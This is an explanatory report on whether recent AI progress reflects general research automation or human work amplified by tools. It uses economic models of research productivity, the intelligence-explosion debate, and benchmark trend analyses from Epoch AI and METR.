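# How to tell AI-driven acceleration of research from human progress amplified by tools

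## What are the two explanations, and why are they hard to tell apart?

Acceleration of research means a rise in the rate of progress. A field that has made steady gains for twenty years and continues at the same pace has not accelerated, however impressive the gains are. When the rate does rise, artificial intelligence (AI) systems may have begun to take over the work of researchers, or people may be doing the research much as before, but in larger numbers and with more money, more computing power and better software. The difference matters because a speed-up that depends on hiring and budgets ends when those stop growing, whereas a company with an AI system that can replace a researcher could run thousands of copies of it.

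This report uses "general research automation" to mean AI systems that can do most kinds of research work, across fields, in place of human researchers. A pure case would be a system that picks a question about battery materials, designs the experiments, has a robotic laboratory run them, interprets unexpected results and decides what to try next, and could then do the same for a question about malaria. Tool-amplified progress is progress that people direct and carry out, made faster by instruments or software that each help with some of the tasks. For example, a spreadsheet does the arithmetic while an analyst decides what to calculate and what the answer means.

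A lot of real work falls in between, with people directing AI that does much of the labour. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. The report covers a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. One participant, who worked at a leading AI company, described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. That was far more than the employee could have built alone, but a person was still using the tools for a purpose that people had set.

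The two explanations are better seen as ends of a scale than as separate categories. Toner and colleagues arrange the tasks of AI R&D as a ladder that rises from software and hardware engineering to running experiments, coming up with ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. A laboratory where AI writes the code and people do everything above that is near the tool end, while one where AI also proposes the experiments and decides which lines of work to drop is near the AI-driven end. The breadth of automation matters too. A system that did all of AI R&D but was useless in chemistry would have automated only one field, and the workshop's participants disagreed about how readily such a system's abilities would carry over to others.

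### Three claims that need separate evidence

People often treat at least three separate claims as one: that AI helps research, that AI causes most of a given speed-up, and that the speed-up leads to further speed-ups.

Evidence that AI helps is easy to find. A successful machine learning researcher told the same workshop that, on well-chosen tasks, AI models can do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. But such tasks may be a small part of the job, and an anecdote like this doesn't show how fast the whole laboratory is progressing.

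Whether AI causes most of a speed-up depends on what else changed at the same time. Suppose a laboratory makes progress twice as fast as it did two years ago, but has also tripled its computing budget and hired many people. If it would still progress at 1.8 times the old rate without AI, then AI helps, but the added hardware and staff account for most of the gain.

A speed-up feeds itself only if each improvement makes the next one easier to get. Plenty of useful software doesn't meet this condition. An optimizing compiler, for example, turns a programmer's code into fast-running machine instructions. Running it on its own code makes the compiler faster, but then the process stops. In a comment under *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky attributed this to flat or bounded output, because a loop with nothing more to feed into it can stall for a very long time.

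### Where the dispute comes from

The statistician I. J. Good made the claim about feedback in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; later writers usually date it to 1965). He opened by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and defined it as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

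Good's argument starts from a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything, so it is little help in understanding the period before such a machine exists. His description of the computers of his own day fits a good tool. In a passage that organism.earth reproduces, he wrote that they were faster and more accurate than people at routine calculation but had less imagination.

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued the matter out in a long series of blog posts, later collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was their word for a fast, local jump in ability, in which one AI system goes in weeks or hours from unremarkable to far smarter than anything else around. (Yudkowsky allowed that a jump lasting two years would serve his argument just as well.)

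Yudkowsky expected it because of a feedback loop that earlier history lacked. Scientific discoveries have always led to more discoveries, but the human brain doing the work stayed much the same. An AI that could rewrite its own thinking algorithms would also be improving its ability to make further improvements. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a bond. If the owner spends the $10 of interest each year, the total received is $30 after three years and grows linearly, *y* = *m*·*t*, where *m* is the yearly payment and *t* the time. If the owner reinvests the interest, the growth at any moment depends on how much has already accumulated, *dy*/*dt* = *m*·*y* (with *m* now the rate of interest), and the curve becomes exponential. He took such equations as a reason to distrust any forecast that simply extends past trends, though he did not think anyone could describe a real AI by solving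 them.

The same reasoning led him to expect a threshold in AI self-improvement. A nuclear chain reaction dies away if each neutron leads to 0.9994 further neutrons on average, and grows if it leads to 1.0006. On this view, a self-improving AI's capabilities stay flat below the critical point and grow rapidly above it.

Hanson began with tools, imagining a company, UberTool, that would use its tools to improve its tools until it could dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that it had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but in the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. The tools had not made its members radically productive, even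 at improving the tools. Hanson thought this was because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson expected AI to develop in the same way, with many developers following common standards and sharing or selling their improvements. The whole sector might then grow very quickly without any one project pulling far ahead. He also estimated what it would take for one project to do so. Twenty deep insights that each made a system twice as effective would multiply to a factor of about a million, or six orders of magnitude, while he put the growth needed to go from unimportance to taking over the world at more than twenty. Yudkowsky answered that most of this growth would not have to happen in a week. He pictured some years of work up to the critical point, then two to six orders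 of magnitude of growth before the AI had advanced nanotechnology, and more growth after that.

Much of the disagreement was about how far intelligence depends on a few large insights and how far on many accumulated details. Yudkowsky pointed out that human brains are vastly more capable than chimpanzee brains but only about four times the volume, which suggests that modest changes in design can produce enormous gains. He added that human thinking has many visible flaws to correct. Hanson was not persuaded, because a person can see that a car's bumper is too heavy without having any idea how to build a car. He later argued, in a 2014 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks through having many good modules, so there is no one place to improve it.

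Hanson did find it plausible that machines would eventually do nearly all mental tasks better than people, so he did not think AI would only ever be a tool. In 2008 he thought past trends were reason to watch for a shift, within a century, to economic growth 100 to 1,000 times faster. He doubted that a single project would cause such a change in a few weeks. He and Yudkowsky largely agreed on the historical facts. In the comments under one of Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias, Hanson remarked that a new thing can be described as unprecedented or as another example of something familiar, depending on which features one picks out. Yudkowsky replied that extending old trends to a self-modifying AI was like extrapolating a bird's flight beyond the atmosphere.

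Taken strictly, "flat or foom" is hard to test, because if almost nothing happens below the threshold, a quiet decade is not evidence for either side. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the likely course of AI development, offered a more testable picture in Planned Obsolescence's *AIs accelerating AI research*, written when GPT-4 was a current model. Cotra thought the usual story, in which people do all the AI research until a superintelligence does all of it, was too all-or-nothing. Researchers were already handing small tasks to language models, which are AI systems trained on text. One researcher put off coding during a six-hour ChatGPT outage until the service came back. If such help makes the next model easier to build, that model can take on harder tasks, researchers hand over more, and each round goes faster. Research might accelerate greatly well before full automation, which would come at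 the end of this process.

Cotra's account gives people something to measure, but it also makes the early evidence harder to interpret, because the first steps towards general research automation look exactly like people using a new tool. Cotra anticipated the objection that calculators, search engines and better programming languages made researchers more productive too, and replied that gains from AI models could be bigger and broader, and could keep growing with each jump in scale. That may well be right, but a measurement from a single year can't confirm it, because it is a claim about how the gains develop over time.

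### Why the obvious evidence fits both

We would expect the number of scientific papers to rise if AI systems were doing research, but also if people did the same research as before and had AI draft the text, if universities hired more staff, or if authors split their results across more papers. An increase in code is no better as evidence, since writing code is on the bottom rung of the ladder and a team can produce far more of it while people still make every decision about what to build. A higher score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, shows that a model has improved but not who or what improved it, and a company that doubles its spending on computing power should expect better scores anyway. Toner and colleagues add that benchmarks do not reflect real working conditions, and at the time of writing they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs.

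The workshop report also describes several paths that AI R&D could take from here. Automation might compound until AI systems are a thousand times as productive as people working alone. It might spread through the work but lose momentum because each improvement yields too little to drive the next. Tasks that AI cannot do might limit overall progress, or people might keep finding new kinds of work that only they can do. An early productivity gain of, say, 20% is compatible with any of these paths.

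Participants with strong views on either side could explain away evidence that seemed to count against them. When AI models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard, those who expected slow progress could see a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame the software around the models. When AI took over a growing share of tasks, those who expected fast progress saw momentum. The sceptics thought AI was taking over the tasks that are easy to describe and check, and would stall on the harder ones. Toner and colleagues concluded that new data might not settle the disagreement in advance.

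### How much a result should count

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favors one explanation over another. It is the probability of the observation under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. Suppose some result, perhaps a jump in the number of papers, has probability 0.9 if general research automation is under way and 0.6 if progress is merely tool-amplified. The ratio is then 1.5 to 1, and someone who began at even odds should now put automation at 60%. That is a small shift, even though the result was very likely under automation, because it was also fairly likely under tool-amplified progress.

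A less expected result can be worth more. If an observation has probability 0.5 under automation and 0.05 under tool-amplified progress, the ratio is 10 to 1, and even odds become about 91%. Absences count as well. If the result with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 fails to appear, the relevant numbers are 0.1 and 0.4, and the failure favours tool-amplified progress by 4 to 1. (That holds only if the 0.9 was right for the date in question, which someone who expects AI to spread as slowly as earlier technologies would dispute.)

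Several weak results can combine into respectable evidence if they are independent. Five that each favor the same explanation by 1.5 to 1 would together favor it by about 7.6 to 1. But more papers, more code and higher scores may all result from the same increase in spending, in which case they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

In a good test, the two explanations predict clearly different results. Someone also has to write the prediction down beforehand, because people otherwise tend to adjust the 0.9 and the 0.6 to fit what happened, as the exchanges at the workshop suggest. Few other causes should be able to produce the same result, because each one raises the probability of seeing it without automation. The usual alternatives are hiring and computing power. Suppose that looking only at laboratories whose staff and computing budgets had stayed level lowered the 0.6 to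 0.2 and left the 0.9 unchanged. The same observation would then favour automation by 4.5 to 1. Such laboratories are hard to find, especially in AI, where staff and computing budgets have tended to grow together with the use of AI.

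## What does each explanation predict about research output?

Economists have a standard equation for research, the idea production function. It relates the pace of progress to the effort that goes in and to what researchers already know. It is a simplification, but it makes it possible to work out what hiring, better tools and general automation would each do to research output before looking at any data:

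*dA*/*dt* = δ·*R*^λ·*A*^φ

Here *A* is the level of technology in a field and *dA*/*dt* is how fast it rises. For computer chips, *A* could be the number of transistors per chip. For AI it is often algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when researchers learn to train an equally good model with half the computing power. *R* is research effort, in the simplest case the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant that sets the scale.

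The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much the pace of research rises when more research is done at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. Economists usually assume λ is lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If it were 0.5, doubling the pace would take four times the effort. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares research with ordinary production. A factory that doubles its staff and machines can at least make twice as many of the same goods, but a second copy of the same paper is worth almost nothing.

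The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. It is higher when existing knowledge helps research, as when engineers use computers to design chips, and lower when earlier researchers have already found the easy ideas. Dividing both sides of the equation by *A* gives the growth rate, *g* = δ·*R*^λ·*A*^(φ−1). When φ is below 1, the exponent on *A* is negative, so an unchanged team produces a smaller percentage improvement each year as the technology advances.

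Research productivity is the growth rate per unit of effort, *g*/*R* = δ·*R*^(λ−1)·*A*^(φ−1). If λ is 1, this simplifies to δ·*A*^(φ−1), which falls as the technology improves whenever φ is below 1.

### Steady progress has needed ever more researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured this decline in a range of industries, products and firms. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Since the rate of improvement stayed roughly the same, research productivity must have fallen by about the same factor.

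For the US economy as a whole, they found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen 41-fold. Growth is the product of the two, so it had slowed to a little over half its earlier rate (23/41 ≈ 0.56). Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews this work and complementary evidence from other papers.

During those decades researchers acquired computers, statistical software and the internet. These tools may well have slowed the decline, but they did not reverse it. This is the normal pattern of tool-amplified progress, in which a field has to keep adding researchers to advance at a steady pace even as their tools improve.

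Research can still yield good returns when ideas get harder to find. Over about four decades, chip density doubled some twenty times while research effort doubled just over four times, so each doubling of effort went with nearly five doublings of density. In the model, steady growth requires *R*^λ to rise as fast as *A*^(1−φ), which makes this ratio equal to λ/(1−φ). Economists call the ratio the return to research, *r*. It determines whether a feedback loop in AI research can keep itself going.

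### Why partial automation has a ceiling

Suppose that a project takes 100 days, and that AI can do 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. That part now takes 8 days and the rest still takes 20, so the project takes 28 days and goes about 3.6 times faster. If the AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, and the gain could never exceed 5 times. In general, when a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster, the whole goes faster by a factor of

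1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who used the same reasoning in the 1960s to show that running parts of a program in parallel may speed it up only a little.

The law assumes that a project needs every task in fixed proportions, but researchers can often change those proportions. If simulations become almost free, a chemist can run thousands of them and do fewer bench trials. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures this flexibility. It is the percentage by which people shift the mix of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. At σ = 0, they cannot substitute at all.

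*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) derives the ceiling for intermediate cases. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour can multiply research output by at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)). For α = 0.8, this ceiling is 5 when σ is 0, as in Amdahl's law, 25 when σ is 0.5, and about 62 when σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline value. Once σ reaches 1, there is no ceiling. Automating the same 80% of tasks can therefore allow a modest gain or an enormous one, depending on σ, which nobody has measured well for research. Real gains would be well below these ceilings, since AI labour is never unlimited.

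Coding shows why a large gain on one task is hard to interpret. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In *Notes*, a series of informal posts from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, Thomas Kwa argues from standard economic assumptions that this increase implies a more than twofold uplift for individual researchers.

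### One step up or many

In a field where research effort grows by 4% a year and the rate of progress is steady, a new tool might double what each researcher gets done. If λ is 1, the rate of progress immediately doubles, but researchers then reach the harder ideas sooner, so the rate drifts back towards its old level. In the model, half of the extra speed is gone after about ten years. The field ends up permanently ahead of where it would have been without the tool, but it progresses no faster than before.

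The boost fades more quickly where research effort is growing quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes in its calculations that AI research effort triples every year. At that pace, half the extra speed from a single tool would disappear in less than five months. A speed-up that lasts two years is therefore fairly good evidence that a single tool isn't the cause in AI, but almost no evidence of this in a field whose workforce grows slowly. A steady stream of new tools would be harder to rule out as the cause.

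General automation would produce repeated rises in research output, because the share of the work that people have to do would keep shrinking. If one task can't substitute for another, the maximum speed-up is 2 times when AI does half of the work, 10 times when it does 90% and 100 times when it does 99%. The automated share is therefore a poor gauge of how close a laboratory is to a large speed-up, since mistaking 99% for 98% would halve the estimated maximum from 100 times to 50.

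AI also has to get faster or cheaper at the tasks it has taken over. If it does 99% of the work but only ten times as fast as people, research overall is just over 9 times faster.

Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of time horizon to estimate how fast the human share might shrink. Time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given success rate (here 50%). If research tasks vary in length as METR's 96 test tasks do, each doubling of the time horizon would automate about 60% of the remaining human work and so multiply the ceiling by 2.5, even with no substitution. But a test suite can hardly include projects that take a person a year, and people may remain necessary longest for those projects.

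### When feedback sustains itself

Now suppose that AI systems do all of AI R&D on a fixed stock of computers. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. Substituting *A* for *R* in the production function makes *dA*/*dt* proportional to *A*^(λ+φ). If λ + φ equals 1, *A* grows exponentially at a constant rate, like the value of Yudkowsky's bond when its owner reinvests the interest. The growth rate rises over time if the sum is greater than 1 and falls if it is less than 1.

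The condition λ + φ > 1 is the same as *r* > 1. Eth and Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate it with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, after which the same hardware runs two AI researchers. In the version that fizzles, the next doublings take 6 papers and then 18. The workforce doubles each time but the work triples, so the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months. In the explosive version the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, and the time falls from 2 months to 1.5 and then to just over 1. If nothing changed the pattern, all the later doublings would fit within 8 months of the start. (Physical limits would, of course, intervene.)

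Ideas get harder to find in both versions. What differs is whether they get harder more slowly than the AI workforce grows.

Progress that eventually fizzles could also be very fast at first. With *r* at 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, Eth and Davidson calculate that AI software would still become about 30 times better in a little under a year. A few months of very fast progress would therefore not show that the process was sustaining itself.

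Their estimates of *r* come from fields where someone has measured both progress and research effort. The central estimate is 0.8 for computer chess and 1.4 for image recognition, where the range is 0.8 to 2.4. After allowing for kinds of progress that these figures miss, they suggest 1 to 4 for AI software. Because the historical gains came while researchers' computing power was growing, they lower this range to between 0.5 and 2 for a period of fixed computing power, which leaves the question open.

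#### The condition under partial automation

As Cotra argued, feedback can begin before AI does everything. Cunningham and colleagues look for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI can speed up AI progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. A 1% improvement in algorithms affects the pace of further improvement directly, through φ, and indirectly, by yielding more capable AI that helps with research. If the two effects together raise the pace by more than 1%, progress accelerates.

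They then estimate how close AI is to that point. They measure capability with the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index (the ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes *r* about 1. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

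The gain per point so far appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when evidence of any benefit from AI was still inconclusive. Anthropic engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% per point, compounded.

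This calculation is too sensitive to its inputs to settle the matter. The same paper lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency, broadly measured, improves tenfold each year. Using that figure instead of threefold, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would then sustain itself. If the true productivity gain were twofold, the return would be only about 4% per point, below both thresholds. An average over 16 points also hides any recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that each point is now worth more than before. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) conclude in a shorter METR note, also titled *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

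In Tadepalli's model, the condition has two parts. The share of tasks that AI can do must grow fast enough, and so must the amount of work AI does with each unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks limit progress, and if only the share grows, a fixed stock of computers must cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for the share and 1.07 for efficiency, where each must exceed 1. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations that vary the uncertain inputs, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability because the simulated ranges only span the published evidence.

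#### Temporary and narrow accelerations

Some accelerations would be real but short. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case where AI improves only one part of the software. If a piece of code already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, for example, AI can at most double its speed. Progress may surge until that part can't be improved further, or until the part that AI doesn't help with becomes the main bottleneck.

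An acceleration could also stay within AI R&D. The loop requires AI to become better at improving AI, and it helps that a computer can check many of the results of this work. Abilities that matter elsewhere might improve more slowly if they depend on scarce data or if success is hard to verify.

### Could computing power hold AI researchers back?

A shortage of computing power might hold back even a very large AI workforce. AI researchers test ideas by training models, so thousands of new ideas are of limited use if there is only enough computing power to try a few. Whether this shortage stops an acceleration depends on how far better thinking can replace experiments.

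Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the question in terms of the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers. If the elasticity is above 1, the condition λ + φ > 1 from the previous section still applies. If it is below 1, extra AI researchers eventually add almost nothing, and growth becomes explosive only if φ > 1. They consider φ > 1 implausible because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

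Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and got two incompatible answers. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. On its own, this suggests that computing power substitutes easily for people, with an elasticity of 2.58. But the leading models grew so fast that the cost of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. When they counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, their estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean no substitution at all.

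The data are too weak to show which of these answers is right. They include only 27 observations, and for every company and year Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research used one-third as much computing power as training, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024.

Eth and Davidson offer several replies to the bottleneck argument. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and abundant AI labour could design experiments better, catch bugs before a run starts and stop a run as soon as the answer is clear. Researchers can also learn from small models. For example, OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

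Advances that make experiments cheaper do not help if useful experiments have to be close to the size of the leading models, because the same advances go into making those models larger. Whitfill and Wu also note that learning from models a thousandth of the size multiplies the number of possible experiments by a fixed amount. That gives a single large increase. To keep accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. They might, but claiming that they will goes further than claiming that small experiments are useful today.

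A related worry is that a new leading model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson answer that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. A 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and still allow a model effectively ten times larger.

Even if computing power eventually limits software progress, a large acceleration could come first. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers an elasticity just below 1 (about 0.83), at which an unlimited supply of AI researchers would raise the pace of software progress to at most about 30 times today's. A failure to accelerate is therefore also ambiguous, since AI might be doing most of the thinking while the wait for experiments limits the pace. METR has looked for such bottlenecks inside Anthropic.

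### Progress per person and progress per unit of effort

Falling research productivity does not count against general automation, because it is compatible with faster progress. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems that improve their successors: each improvement can require more work while improvements still arrive faster in calendar time. A better test separates the human researchers, *H*, from total research effort, *R*, which includes the work of AI:

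*g*/*H* = (*R*/*H*) × (*g*/*R*)

Progress per human researcher equals total effort per human researcher times research productivity, which is progress per unit of effort. Suppose AI raises total effort 100-fold while the number of human researchers stays the same, and ideas become 20 times harder to find. Research productivity then falls to a twentieth of its old level, but progress per human researcher rises fivefold.

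A single tool raises effort per person once, and then the old decline resumes. In the Moore's law data, research productivity has halved about every ten years, so at that rate a tool that doubled every researcher's output would offset about a decade of decline. If the cause is general automation, progress per person should keep rising, while progress per unit of total effort may keep falling.

Total effort is hard to count, however. Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by the wage of skilled workers, so money spent on equipment also counts as effort. If AI labour becomes very cheap, a huge amount of it would count as little effort under this method, and research productivity would seem to recover. Cunningham and colleagues note that no existing price index suits AI R&D, where computing gets rapidly cheaper and wages do not. They also found almost no public data on what the companies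 spend running AI for their own research.

Progress per person is easier to calculate, but it can rise just because each researcher has more computing power. AI progress so far has also come with rapid hiring, with staff at the leading companies growing two- to threefold each year between 2023 and 2025. The more conservative estimates put algorithmic improvement at about the same rate.

| | Tool-amplified progress | General research automation | What else could give the same result |
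|---|---|---|---|
| **Headcount** | Steady progress needs a growing research workforce, and slows when hiring stops. | Progress continues or speeds up with level or falling headcount, and progress per person keeps rising. | More computing power or equipment for each researcher. |
| **Persistence** | Each tool gives one step up, which fades unless another tool follows. | Repeated rises as the human share of the work shrinks. They continue without extra hardware only if the feedback is strong enough. | A run of unrelated tools, or AI revenue that pays for more chips and staff. |
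| **Breadth** | Large gains on the tasks that suit the tool, and small gains elsewhere. | The same systems take over most kinds of research work, in many fields. | A widely useful tool, as the computer was. Automation of AI R&D alone would look similar within that field. |
| **Bottlenecks** | Tasks that only people can do become the limit, and overall gains level off. | Human bottlenecks disappear one after another, leaving computing power, experiments and physical equipment as the limits. | A shortage of computing power can slow progress under either explanation. |

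## Has AI progress sped up, and what can a bend in the trend show?

Researchers need to show that AI progress has sped up before they can explain why. On a chart of model scores by release date, steady progress makes a straight line, and a change in the rate makes a bend, or trend break. But people readily see bends in a dozen scattered points, even when the rate hasn't changed.

Analysts fit several curves to the same scores. A straight line, *y* = *a* + *b*·*t*, has one rate of progress, *b*. A bent line has one rate before some date and another after it. An accelerating curve such as *y* = *a* + *b*·*t* + *c*·*t*² has a rate that keeps rising. The bent line always fits past scores at least as well as the straight one, because it can also bend to fit random noise. Analysts can compare the curves more fairly by hiding the latest scores, fitting each curve to the earlier ones and measuring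 how far its predictions miss the hidden scores. A bend that only fits noise will usually make those predictions worse.

### Epoch AI's test

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied this test to four measures: Epoch's capabilities index (the ECI), METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems. It compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date.

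For the ECI, they began with models released up to June 2024, fitted each curve, and checked its predictions for the following six months. Then they added one more model and repeated the process. The best curve was the one with the smallest root mean square error (the square root of the average squared miss). They also dropped observations to see whether the best curve changed, and prepared the data in four different ways, partly because a company that releases models more often can appear to progress faster.

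Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. On any single measure, though, several accelerating curves fit about as well. We therefore cannot tell from the data whether progress moved to a new steady rate or has kept speeding up, which is what we would expect from general research automation.

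WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and AI companies have not focused their training on such conditions. But its data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis could easily have missed a bend. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

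The date of the change is less certain than the change itself. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the ECI had grown 90% faster from April 2024 and the time horizon 40% faster from October 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the bend in the ECI. Either the estimated date is off by some months or part of the cause came earlier. Companies were also expanding reinforcement learning and letting models use more computing power per answer, and Epoch could not separate the effects of these changes from that of reasoning itself.

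### How the index and the time horizon work

Epoch AI calculates the ECI from at least four benchmark scores per model, drawn from more than three dozen benchmarks. Since 60% on an easy test means less than 60% on a hard one, the method estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulty together:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*·(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If *a* is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it should score 88%. Fitting these values to all the scores at once makes it possible to compare two models that share no benchmark. The final scale places Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention.

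METR researchers introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The calculation is similar, but the difficulty of a task comes from people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

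probability of success = 1/(1 + e^(−*b*·(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and *b* sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is *h*, the task length at which that probability is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve reaches 80%.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the AI has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. A GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

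METR (2026) revised its estimates in January after expanding its task set from 170 to 228 tasks. The table gives the number of days the 50% horizon took to double, with METR's error ranges where it calculated them.

| Models released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days, using old estimates for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
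| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Both columns show faster growth in recent years, but the change of tasks alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a month. Uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans affects the trend less. ErnestScribbler (2026) re-analysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that allowing for this uncertainty in various ways changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons of individual models are much less certain, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger testers did the harder tasks, a question the public data could not settle.

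### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6. On Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index, the AECI, the new model scored far above the company's earlier trend. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated the gain at about six months of progress in two months.

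In Anthropic's own calculations, the size of the speedup depends heavily on where one puts the bend. The rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (a factor of 1.86) if the bend is at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (a factor of 4.28) if it is one model later, at Opus 4.6. The second estimate depends almost entirely on Mythos.

Todd considered several explanations. Anthropic might have trained an unusually large model: Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested it was about five times larger. That would bring future gains forward, but the company could not keep raising its computing power at that rate. Anthropic had also been behind other companies on the index, so it might have been catching up. Or the score might be a fluke, since one model is weak evidence of a trend.

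Todd doubted the explanation that would matter most here, that AI had made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to progress three times as fast. He thought a realistic gain in their productivity was about 1.6 times, which would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2 times because research also needs computing power. He also mentioned that models might be learning general skills of planning and correcting errors, which would make longer tasks progressively easier. He favoured a large model, catching up or chance as the explanation, but ruled nothing out.

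Todd also predicted that if the jump was as large as the AECI suggested, Mythos would have an 80% time horizon of about 6 hours. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, gives METR's eventual figure as 4 hours. That is less than Todd predicted but four times the 1 hour he gave for Opus 4.6, so the jump also appeared outside Anthropic's own tests.

The next public model, Claude Opus 4.7, supported the idea that size was responsible. It belongs to a smaller class of models, and Anthropic announced it nine days after Mythos. It scored about 1 point above the old AECI trend, while Mythos had scored 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. If AI had already made all of Anthropic's research much faster, we would expect Opus to show some of the benefit too. But Mythos had little time to help with Opus 4.7, so this is only modest evidence against AI help.

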